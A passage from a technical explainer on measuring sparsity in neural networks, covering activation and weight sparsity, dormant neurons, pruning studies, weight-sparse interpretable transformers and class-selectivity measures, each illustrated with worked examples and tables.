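A ReLU gate would be 0 for neurons 2 and 3, which would make their entries in the intermediate vector 0 too, whereas with SiLU no entry is zero. Ignoring small gate values would be a mistake, because neuron 2 has a gate of only −0.07 but the second-largest intermediate value.

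### Top-p and critical sparsity

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) handles the lack of zeros by setting some entries to zero and checking whether the model still works. Its top-p rule keeps the entries with the largest absolute values until those values sum to at least a fraction *p* of the vector's L1 norm, then sets the rest to zero. The sparsity is the share of entries set to zero.

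The intermediate vector in the example has an L1 norm of 3.27. For *p* = 0.8, the kept entries must add up to at least 2.62. The two largest add up to 2.68, so the rule removes the other two and the sparsity is 50%. For *p* = 0.9, the target is 2.95 and reaching it takes three entries, so the sparsity is 25%.

The same *p* can have very different effects on the other vectors. With *p* = 0.9, applying the rule to the gate keeps only neuron 1, for a sparsity of 75%, but discards neuron 2's large contribution. Applying it to the up-projection removes one entry, for a sparsity of 25%, but that entry belongs to neuron 1, which has the largest intermediate value.

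Szatkowski and colleagues therefore compare vectors by how sparsifying them affects accuracy. They applied a range of *p* values to every layer of each model and recorded the average sparsity and accuracy. They define "critical sparsity" as the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. They tested pretrained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on nine tasks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and trivia. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the tasks.

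| Model (parameters) | Input | Up-projection | Gate | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 29% | 33% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 51% | 42% | 53% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 28% | 29% | 27% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 37% | 31% | 28% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 42% | 29% | 17% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 39% | 43% | 40% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 54% | 52% | 40% | 66% |

The intermediate vector tolerated the most zeros in every model. Computing it takes over two-thirds of the layer's work, so saving time requires predicting which entries will be small. Larger models generally tolerated more zeros, but the trend is uneven. For example, the 3B Qwen model tolerated more than the 32B one.

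Further training to follow instructions raised the intermediate sparsity figure for the largest Gemma model from 74% to 84%. Szatkowski and colleagues say that such differences are consistent across the architectures they tested, but their table shows a fall from 71% to 60% for the 3B Qwen model.

The task also matters. For LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens, the intermediate figure was 51% on WinoGrande and 83% on PIQA, two tests of common sense. Models generally tolerated more zeros on tasks where they were more accurate, though not reliably.

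Critical sparsity measures the share of activations that can be forced to zero before a model's accuracy falls more than 1% below its original value. Because accuracy is part of the definition, a correlation between critical sparsity and accuracy would be weak evidence that sparsity helps a model perform well. The definition can also give silly results. A model that is only guessing on a two-choice test would have a critical sparsity close to 100%, because it would be about as accurate with nearly all its activations zeroed. The 1% margin is also small enough that the figure for a single task could be quite noisy. A model that gets 500 of 1,000 questions right exceeds the margin if it loses more than five correct answers.

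The sparsity figures for Nemotron-H (93%) and Llama 3.1 8B (52%) also can't be compared directly. The first is the percentage of activations that the model itself sets to zero, and the second is the percentage that can be set to zero before accuracy suffers. Nemotron-H might well tolerate more zeros than it already has.

Outliers can distort top-p, because one huge entry can account for most of the L1 norm. For neuron n6 from the previous section, with activations (15, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), top-p with *p* = 0.75 keeps only the 15 and gives a sparsity of 83%. Szatkowski and colleagues think such outliers explain some unusually high figures in the largest Gemma model. Otherwise, the exact rule seems to matter little, since keeping a fixed number of entries (top-k) gave very similar accuracy at each level of sparsity.

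### Averages and dead neurons

Even in a ReLU network, the share of zeros can hide large differences between layers. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 hidden neurons per layer. They counted how many neurons were nonzero for a single token, at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

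| Layer | Used per token | Used per sequence | Used per batch | Zeros, all neurons | Zeros, used neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 96% | 69% |
| Second | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 93% | 91% |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 97% | 97% |
| Sixth | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 97% | 97% |

The first and last layers are almost equally sparse by the usual measure, with 96% and 97% zeros. But 87% of the first layer's neurons were never active in the batch, and the rest were active for 31% of tokens on average. In the last layer, nearly all neurons were active at least once, each for about 3% of tokens on average. As in Leon's parity network, neurons that were never active account for most of the first layer's sparsity.

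A neuron that is silent for 8,192 tokens might not be dead. Wild and Anderson tested this early in training, at step 50,000 of a million, by taking the neurons that were unused in one batch, about 30% of the total, and forcing them to stay at zero for the rest of training. This made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, but doing the same to a random 30% ruined performance. Some neurons that were unused very early in training did switch on later.

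Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in T5's first layer in a sample of 409,600 tokens. The least active neuron responded to about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four, so it would probably have looked dead in a batch of 8,192. But 99% of the neurons responded to more than 1% of tokens, which would be over 80 tokens in such a batch. Sample size therefore can't explain most of the gap between the two studies, which must come mainly from differences in the models or their training.

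The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may be one reason so many neurons go unused. When Wild and Anderson cut it to a third, the share of first-layer neurons in use rose from 13% to 37%. They also trained a new model, making each layer only as wide as the number of neurons the first model had used in that layer. The new first layer had 7,455 neurons but used only 18% of them, and the model performed substantially worse than the first. A count of dead neurons is therefore a poor guide to how wide a layer needs to be.

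Measured sparsity also depends on the text. Cetin and colleagues found that parts of web addresses activated few neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. The first tokens of a sequence activated far more neurons than later ones. The same model would therefore look less sparse on a sample of short sequences than on a sample of long ones.

Some papers also average sparsity over training. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) averages "training sparsity" over many training steps but measures "testing sparsity" at the last evaluation. If sparsity rises during training, the training figure will be lower even if training and test data give the same sparsity at every step.

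### The dormant neuron score

Researchers who study reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, often count "dormant" neurons instead. The usual definition comes from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*:

score of neuron *i* = (average |activation| of neuron *i*) / (average |activation| over all neurons in the layer)

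A neuron is dormant if its score is at most a threshold *τ*. When *τ* = 0, a dormant neuron is a dead one. In the example table from the first section, the average activations of n1 to n5 are 1.33, 2, 1, 0 and 3.33, and the layer average is 1.53. The scores are therefore 0.87, 1.30, 0.65, 0 and 2.17. The scores in a layer average 1 under Sokar and colleagues' formula, although they say the scores sum to 1. This matters to anyone reusing their thresholds, because if the scores of 512 neurons summed to 1, a threshold of 0.1 would label nearly all of them dormant.

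Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons rose steadily as networks learned to play Atari games. This seems to happen because the values the network is trained to predict keep changing. When they trained an image classifier with fixed labels, the share fell, but when they repeatedly shuffled the labels, it jumped at each shuffle. Resetting dormant neurons during training, a method they call ReDo, made the networks play better.

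The score measures average size, so a useless neuron and one that responds strongly to rare inputs can both score low. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise, in a layer with an average activation of 1. Its score is 0.01, which makes it dormant under the thresholds of 0.025 and 0.1 that Sokar and colleagues used with ReDo. Harmless rescaling of the kind described earlier also changes the scores. Multiplying n5's activations by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 pushes every other neuron's score below 0.1.

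Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, object that the score misses neurons that are always on. A ReLU neuron that is always on only passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. They recommend looking at the distribution of firing rates, meaning the share of inputs that activate each neuron. In one experiment, a network had to tell apart two kinds of image, then two others, and so on. ReDo removed most of the near-silent neurons, but many of the rest were then active for 75–95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies they compared. In another, which gradually added new classes, ReDo left more neurons dormant than ordinary training did (62.3% against 50.0%) and had lower accuracy.

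Robine and colleagues adjusted each neuron to be active for about half of its inputs. On the sequence of two-class problems, this raised a ReLU network's accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Lower sparsity therefore went with better performance, at least for networks that have to keep learning new tasks.

Other critics think the score should use gradients, which determine how much training changes a neuron. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, keep the formula but replace each activation with the size of its gradient. They argue that activation size is a poor guide in networks with non-ReLU functions, normalisation layers (which rescale activations) or several branches. In one such network, which controlled a simulated walking dog, ReDo reset many neurons that still had large gradients. On simpler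 networks the two scores worked about equally well. The three experiments isolating these features used only three runs per method, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

A low dormant share does not guarantee good performance either. *PRIME* (2026), a study of drones that provide emergency communications, compares two methods that both kept the share at about 10–18%. The reward for one of them dropped suddenly, although its dormant share did not rise.

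Comparing the share of dormant neurons across papers is risky because the definition varies. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) cites Sokar and colleagues for its formula, but counts activations below a fixed cutoff such as 0.00001, without dividing by the layer average. For tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, *Hadamard Representation* (2024) treats neurons stuck near either extreme as dormant. It finds that about 40% of tanh neurons become dormant, compared with 60% for ReLU. The original formula would give a neuron stuck near 1 a high score. Such a neuron is also worse than a dead ReLU neuron in one respect, because it adds a constant to the next layer, while a dead ReLU neuron adds nothing.

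### Raising sparsity on purpose

If sparsity itself made networks more accurate, increasing it should help. Most experiments aim only to skip computation without losing accuracy.

Cetin and colleagues trained ReLU-gated language models with and without an L1 penalty on the intermediate activations. Without the penalty, their 1.5-billion-parameter model activated an average of 911 of the 5,632 hidden neurons in each layer, making it 84% sparse. With the penalty they recommend, the average fell below 30, or more than 99% sparse. They also compared models with and without this penalty on seven reasoning tasks.

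| Parameters | Mean accuracy without penalty | Mean accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1B | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5B | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2B | 49.1% | 48.8% |

Cetin and colleagues attribute these differences to chance, which is plausible, although the two largest models both did slightly worse with the penalty. Even with a somewhat stronger penalty, the loss on predicting text stayed within 2% of the original. Performance began to drop when fewer than about 0.5% of neurons (28 per layer) were active, so the recommended setting is close to the limit. The increased sparsity let the 2B model process text 20.5% faster. Cutting active neurons by a factor of about 30 barely changed accuracy, so a model's share of zeros is a poor guide to its accuracy in this range.

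In a top-k layer, the designers choose how many activations to keep, so measuring the sparsity reveals nothing about what the network learned. Li and colleagues trained a version of ViT that kept only the 128 largest activations in each feedforward layer. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 74.83%, against 74.85% for the standard version. When they replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones, its accuracy was 30.8%, against 25.4% for the standard version. The sparser network was less prone to memorising wrong labels, which is some evidence that enforced sparsity can help when the training data are bad. *Spark Transformer* (2025) builds top-k into a language model and uses part of the input to predict which neurons will matter, so the first half of the layer can skip computation too.

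Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026), in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, forced weights and activations into sparse patterns that graphics processors can handle quickly. Training was 1.4 to 1.7 times faster, and the models performed as well as usual on their benchmarks. But the last part of training was dense, so the result does not show that a model kept sparse to the end would do as well.

High sparsity in one vector can also have little effect on the whole model. When *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* replaced SiLU with ReLU, about 88% of the values entering the final step of the feedforward layer were zero. Across all the model's weight multiplications, the figure was only about 24%.

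Kurtz and colleagues raised activation sparsity in image classifiers by retraining with a penalty based on the Hoyer measure and setting activations below a cutoff to zero. The classifiers lost less than 0.3% accuracy. But each layer's cutoff had a fairly sharp limit, beyond which even long retraining could not restore the accuracy. They note that accuracy tends to decline more gradually when weights are removed.

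## Weight sparsity and what pruning shows about accuracy

Measuring weight sparsity doesn't require a dataset, but it requires a rule for what counts as zero, because ordinary ("dense") training leaves almost no weight at exactly zero. The weights start as random decimals and move in small steps, and nothing makes them stop at zero. Even weight decay, a common addition to training, only shrinks weights towards zero by multiplying each one by a number slightly below 1 at every step.

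"Weight sparsity" can mean the share of weights that are exactly zero, the share with magnitude below a threshold, or the degree to which a few large weights dominate the total magnitude. Exact zeros are common only in networks that have been pruned or trained under a sparsity constraint. The example below applies all three definitions to eight invented weights: 0.80, −0.50, 0.30, 0.20, −0.10, 0.05, −0.03 and 0.02.

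| Measure | Original | All weights halved | Four smallest set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact zeros | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Below 0.06 in size | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| Gini index | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Halving the weights makes the list look sparser under the threshold but not under the Gini index, which is scale-invariant. However, a Gini index of 0.54 doesn't reveal how many weights the network could do without. The only way to find out is to remove some and test it. (Two further measures, the active subnetwork and absolute weight entropy, come up later with the studies that track sparsity during training.)

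### Rescaling changes the number of near-zeros

The harmless rescaling described earlier also changes the size of individual weights. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) write the contribution of a neuron without a bias as *v* · max(0, *u* · *x*), which stays the same when *u* is multiplied by any positive *λ* and *v* is divided by it.

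Take a neuron with one incoming weight of 0.02 and one outgoing weight of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.03.

| Version | Incoming | Outgoing | Near-zeros | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rescaled by 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Either one, with the incoming weight normalised to 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The two networks produce the same output for every input, but half the weights are near zero in one and none are in the other. Counting exact zeros avoids this problem, since ten times zero is still zero.

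A scale-invariant formula only partly solves this problem, as with activations, because rescaling one neuron in the previous layer changes only one of the next neuron's incoming weights. Dividing each layer's weights by their average size corrects for differences between layers but not between neurons in the same layer.

Normalising each neuron separately works better. Starting from the first layer, one multiplies every neuron's incoming weights by a factor that makes their absolute values add up to 1, and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor. Networks that differ only by rescaling then end up with identical weights, as in the last row of the table. But the number of near-zero weights still depends on whether one normalises the incoming or the outgoing weights. If the neuron had two outgoing weights of 0.5, normalising the incoming side would give 1, 0.01 and 0.01, with two near-zeros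 out of three, while normalising the outgoing side would give 0.02, 0.5 and 0.5, with only one.

The product of the weights along a path from input to output avoids this choice, because the factors cancel. There are too many paths to list, about 10⁵³ for the image classifier ResNet18 according to *Path-conditioned training* (2026), but the sum of the absolute products can be computed in one pass through the network. Gonon and colleagues timed this at 15 milliseconds for ResNet18. They also prove that, if no input value is larger than 1, pruning changes the network's output by at most the drop in this sum. Removing either weight in the example lowers the sum by 0.01 in both versions of the neuron. Pruning by the size of individual weights could remove the neuron's connection in one version and keep it in the other. Gonon and colleagues' framework covers most standard components of image networks,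 but not attention, so it doesn't apply to a whole transformer.

Smooth functions such as SiLU don't scale in this way. But the gated layers described earlier multiply the up-projection by the gate, so scaling a neuron's up-projection weights by 10 and its outgoing weights by 1/10 doesn't change the output. Thresholds are therefore unreliable for current language models too.

### Nominal and effective sparsity

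Counting exact zeros can still understate how sparse a network is. If pruning removes all of a neuron's outgoing weights, its incoming weights no longer affect the output, even though they aren't zero. *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) calls the share of removed weights "direct" sparsity, though it is often known as nominal sparsity. It calls the share of weights with no influence on the output "effective" sparsity.

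In a small example, pruning removes 11 of a network's 21 connections, for a direct sparsity of 52%. Five of the ten remaining connections touch neurons that are cut off from the input or the output. Counting these as removed too gives an effective sparsity of 16 out of 21, or 76%. The pruned network is really 4.2 times smaller than the original, rather than the 2.1 times calculated from direct sparsity.

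The gap can be much larger. When Vysogorets and Kempe randomly removed 99% of the weights in LeNet-300-100, a small classifier of handwritten digits, the network became effectively about 1,000 times smaller, rather than 100 times. A rough estimate explains the difference. The network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs, which makes 266,200 weights, of which about 2,660 survive. Each neuron in the second hidden layer starts with ten outgoing weights and has about a 90% chance of losing them all, so only about ten of these neurons still connect to the output. They receive signals from fewer than 30 neurons in the first hidden layer, each with about eight surviving inputs. This leaves roughly 250 weights that can still affect the output.

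The choice of measure can also change which pruning method looks best. SynFlow, which removes weights before training, scores each weight by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along every path through it and summing the products. A disconnected weight scores zero and is removed in the next round, so SynFlow's direct and effective sparsity are almost equal. When Vysogorets and Kempe plotted accuracy against direct sparsity for LeNet-300-100, SynFlow appeared to beat another method, SNIP, but the advantage disappeared when they used effective sparsity. The choice between the two measures usually matters little until at least 90% of the weights have been removed.

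Biases complicate the definition slightly. A neuron with no surviving inputs but a positive bias still sends a constant to the next layer, so its outgoing weights affect the output. One can add its contribution to the next layer's biases and then delete the neuron without changing the output.

### Filters that vanish without pruning

Ordinary training can also make whole filters useless. A filter is the set of weights that produces one feature map. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt trained a network with seven convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes (*On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2018). Many of its filters ended up inactive for every training image.

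They counted a filter as inactive if its largest activation over the whole training set was no more than 10⁻¹². Their second test used batch normalisation, which standardises each filter's output and then multiplies it by a learned scale. They flagged filters whose scale was below 0.001. The two counts nearly always agreed to within a few percentage points. They also ran the kind of check any threshold needs by setting the flagged filters to zero, and the test error didn't change.

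The number of inactive filters depended heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. SGD, the simplest, uses roughly the same step size for all weights, while adaptive optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight. The table gives some of the results from the activation test.

| Optimiser and penalty | CIFAR-10 inactive filters | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 inactive filters | CIFAR-100 test error |
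|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, L2 of 0.00001 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% | 39.0% |
| Adam, no penalty | 3% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.0001 | 71% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.001 | 85% | 13.1% | 77% | 39.0% |
| Adam, weight decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |

An L2 penalty adds a term to each weight's gradient that pulls the weight towards zero, while weight decay shrinks the weight directly after the step. The difference matters with Adam because it enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, so a filter that gets little gradient from the task shrinks faster under an L2 penalty than under weight decay.

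Mehta and colleagues think that the process by which filters become inactive starts with those that respond to few images. A ReLU filter gets a gradient only from images that activate it, but the penalty shrinks it at every step. Training with Adam produced more of these filters than training with SGD, especially in later layers. Mehta and colleagues call them "selective", but their measure doesn't use class labels and is a form of lifetime sparsity. An easier task also left more filters inactive, with 70% inactive for pictures of objects on a clean background and 57% for a cluttered one.

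On CIFAR-10, two of the networks in the table have the same test error, although one has no inactive filters and the other has 71%. On CIFAR-100, a moderate L2 penalty with Adam raised the share of inactive filters from 0% to 47% and lowered the error by 3.7 points. The improvement probably came from the penalty itself rather than the sparsity, because weight decay lowered the error slightly further with only 3% of filters inactive.

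Counting filters also gives a different figure from counting weights. Removing the inactive filters from the 47% network eliminated 74% of its convolutional weights, because removing a filter also makes the next layer's weights applied to its output unnecessary.

### Pruning and test accuracy

Pruning gives better evidence of how sparsity affects accuracy than comparing separately trained networks does, because researchers set the network's sparsity. In iterative magnitude pruning, they train a network, remove the smallest weights (often 20% of those remaining), train it again and repeat.

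Moderate pruning often improves test accuracy. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) pruned several image classifiers in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, where "generalization" means test error rather than the gap between training and test error. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 with 83% of its weights removed still had lower test error than the unpruned network, as did VGG-16, a larger network, with 99% removed.

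However, each round of pruning includes another round of training. Jin and colleagues therefore trained dense networks for the same number of steps, with the same learning rate schedule, without pruning them. On the standard datasets, these networks did as well as the best pruned ones or better, so the apparent benefit of sparsity came from the longer training. For VGG-16, the dense networks' test errors were indistinguishable from those of the pruned networks at every sparsity below 99%.

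The result was different when some of the training images had random wrong labels. The best pruned network beat the dense one in 11 of 13 combinations of network, dataset and noise level, and matched it in the other two. For VGG-16, pruning lowered the test error by 5.2 points with 15% wrong labels, 16.1 with 30% and 34.6 with 60%. Extra training alone didn't reproduce most of these gains. Making the dense network narrower, with no extra training, came much closer. The table shows how many percentage points worse than pruning each alternative was on noisy labels, with ranges covering different datasets and noise levels. Negative numbers mean the alternative did better.

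| Network | Dense, trained as long as the pruned one | Dense but narrower, normal training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0 to 2.6 | −4 to 0.4 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.4 to 14.5 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 3.6 to 34.2 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| ResNet-32 | 0 to 4.8 | 0 to 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.3 | 0.36 |

A narrower dense network, which has fewer weights but hardly any that are zero, gets most of the benefit of pruning when some training labels are wrong. This benefit apparently comes from having fewer weights, whether or not the network is sparse. With fewer weights, a network has less capacity to memorise the wrong labels. In the dense VGG-16, the average training loss was only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on wrongly labelled images than on the others. In the best pruned versions, the difference was 1.38 to 2.97, so these networks had learned the correct labels but largely not the wrong ones.

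On clean data, narrowing did worse than pruning on four of the five benchmarks, which is consistent with longer training being the cause there. Jin and colleagues studied only image classifiers. They ran each experiment three times, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Sparse double descent

When some training labels are wrong, pruning more weights doesn't always improve test accuracy. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) changed 20%, 40% or 80% of the training labels, then pruned LeNet-300-100 on handwritten digits and ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets. As they removed more weights, test accuracy typically went through four phases.

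| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Light | about the same as the dense network | about the same as the dense network |
| Critical | still high, about to fall | falls, then starts to rise |
| Sweet | lower | rises to a peak, often above the dense network |
| Collapsed | falls sharply | falls sharply |

In the critical phase, the network can still fit the wrong labels but does worse on new images. In the sweet phase, it no longer has enough weights to fit them all. The sweet phase generally began above 90% sparsity, which takes eleven rounds of removing 20% of the remaining weights. Researchers who stopped at 80% could easily conclude that sparsity hurts, while those who compared only 80% with 95% could conclude that it helps.

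The pattern also appeared when He and colleagues removed weights at random, and when they restarted each pruned network from new random weights. Extra training is an unlikely explanation, because restarting discards what the network learned in earlier rounds.

The pattern rarely appeared without wrong labels, possibly because the dip is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. It also mostly disappeared when He and colleagues used each network's best test accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy. Then accuracy generally rose until early in the sweet phase, with only a slight drop in the critical phase. Whether sparsity lowers accuracy can therefore depend on when training stops.

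Why the pattern occurs is less clear. One popular idea is that pruning leads networks to "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. To test this, He and colleagues restored the pruned weights, starting from zero, and continued training at a low learning rate. The networks quickly overfitted, which suggests that the sparse solutions weren't in a flat region of the dense network's possible weights. He and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how far the weights move from their starting values. This distance tracked test accuracy well for the digits but less clearly for CIFAR. They suggest that the weaker match may be due to rescaling, which can change the distance without changing what the network does.

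Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* that removing more weights before training improves a theoretical guarantee on test performance, up to a point. If too few weights remain, a network can fit its training data by memorising noise but do no better than guessing on new data.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers also use weight sparsity to make networks easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to exactly zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero in the sparsest models.

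This figure needs some qualification because the limit didn't apply to an extra table that helps predict the next token from the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, this table has about 4.2 million entries. Many neurons also died during training, although Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving each neuron at least four nonzero weights. The weights of a dead neuron do nothing, so the effective sparsity may be higher than the nominal sparsity.

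To measure how understandable a model was, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and other components, and the weights connecting them) that could still do the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The quotation mark circuit had nine connections: one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention layer copies the answer to the end of the string.

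When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer of them to be nonzero, circuits became smaller but the model predicted text less well. When they kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model wider, circuits became smaller and the model predicted text better. The percentage of zeros rises in both cases. In the second case, for example, a model with 1 million nonzero weights is 90% sparse if it has 10 million weights in total and 99% sparse if it has 100 million. Sparser models can therefore look worse or better depending on what the researchers hold constant.

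Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense ones of similar ability, partly because graphics processors can't take much advantage of scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, lists both problems as unsolved.

Smaller circuits may also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 components for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", compared with about 10 components for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". In another test, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability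 of 81% on a new type of sentence, while many of the circuits extracted from it gave that pronoun a probability near zero. The search can evidently assemble a working circuit that the model doesn't use. This is a problem with the search, and weight-sparse training may still make models easier to understand.

Single weights can be tested without searching for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. The weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On text not used to write the rules, 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably in a model from Gao and colleagues.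 In the fairest comparison, between two other models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights still have no simple description.

Pruning a network after training may not bring the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, pruned image transformers with Wanda, a method that scores each weight by its size times the typical size of the activation it multiplies. The pruned models' circuits had about 2.5 times fewer connections, but their neurons were not consistently more selective or easier to interpret.

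## Measures of class selectivity compared on the same neurons

All measures of class selectivity relate a neuron's activations to class labels, but they can give results for the same neuron that differ even more sharply than those of sparsity measures. Some use only the few images that activate the neuron most, while others use averages over all images.

| Measure | Definition | Range |
|---|---|---|
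| Class selectivity index | (highest class mean − mean of the other classes) / (sum of the two) | 0 to 1 |
| Precision | share of the neuron's top images, often 60, that belong to one class | 0 to 1 |
| Localist selectivity | whether every image of one class activates the neuron more than any other image does | yes or no |
| Recall at perfect precision | share of a class's images that activate the neuron more than any image from another class | 0 to 1 |
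| Maximum informedness | highest value of recall + specificity − 1, over all classes and cutoffs | 0 to 1 |
| Mutual information | average reduction in uncertainty about the class once the activation is known, in bits | 0 to log₂(number of classes) |
| Overlap (IoU) | area where the unit is strongly active *and* a concept is present / area where either is true | 0 to 1 |

Recall is the share of a class's images above a cutoff, and specificity is the share of all other images below it. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Morcos and colleagues adapted the index from neuroscience. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) call it CCMAS, for "class-conditional mean activation selectivity", in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*.

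### Scores for the example neurons

The next table applies the measures to the example neurons, whose six inputs belong to classes A, A, B, B, C and C. It shows precision and overlap for class A. Precision uses the top two images because each class has only two, and averages over all ways of breaking ties. The overlap score normally compares areas within images, but this version counts an image as active if the activation is above zero.

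| Measure | n1 (4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | n2 (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | n3 (6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | n4 (all 0) | n5 (5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0) | n6 (15, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 by convention | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Localist | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Recall at perfect precision | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maximum informedness | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
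| Mutual information | 0.92 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Overlap | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The index is 1 for both n1 and n3, although n3 responds to only one of the two images in class A. Every other measure gives n3 a lower score. The index reaches 1 whenever a neuron is silent for all classes but one, however few images of that class activate it.

Neuron n5 has the opposite problem. Its class means are 5, 5 and 0, so the index is (5 − 2.5)/(5 + 2.5) = 0.33. But n5 separates C from the other classes as reliably as n1 separates A, and the two neurons have the same mutual information with the class. Before the activation is known, the three classes are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. For n1, an activation of 4 identifies the class as A, while an activation of 0 leaves B and C equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Two-thirds of the inputs give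 0, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.67 bits and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. For n5, an activation of 0 identifies the class as C and an activation of 5 leaves A and B equally likely, so the calculation is the same.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be low even for an informative unit, if its information is spread thinly over all the classes, and they repeated their analyses with mutual information. In one comparison, networks with batch normalisation had lower class selectivity than networks without it, but their feature maps had higher mutual information. Someone who saw only the index could wrongly conclude that these units carried less information about class.

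Mutual information is harder to estimate than the index because researchers usually have to sort activations, which are rarely whole numbers, into bins. If the bins are so narrow that each contains one image, every activation identifies its image and therefore its class. Adding a tiny amount of noise to n2 would then raise its mutual information from 0 to the maximum of 1.58 bits.

*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) uses a related measure, Kullback-Leibler selectivity, which is the largest divergence between the distribution of a neuron's activations for any one class and its distribution overall. It is 1.58 bits for both n1 and n5, and 0.42 for n3. It is therefore high both for a neuron that is active for one class and for a neuron that is silent for one class.

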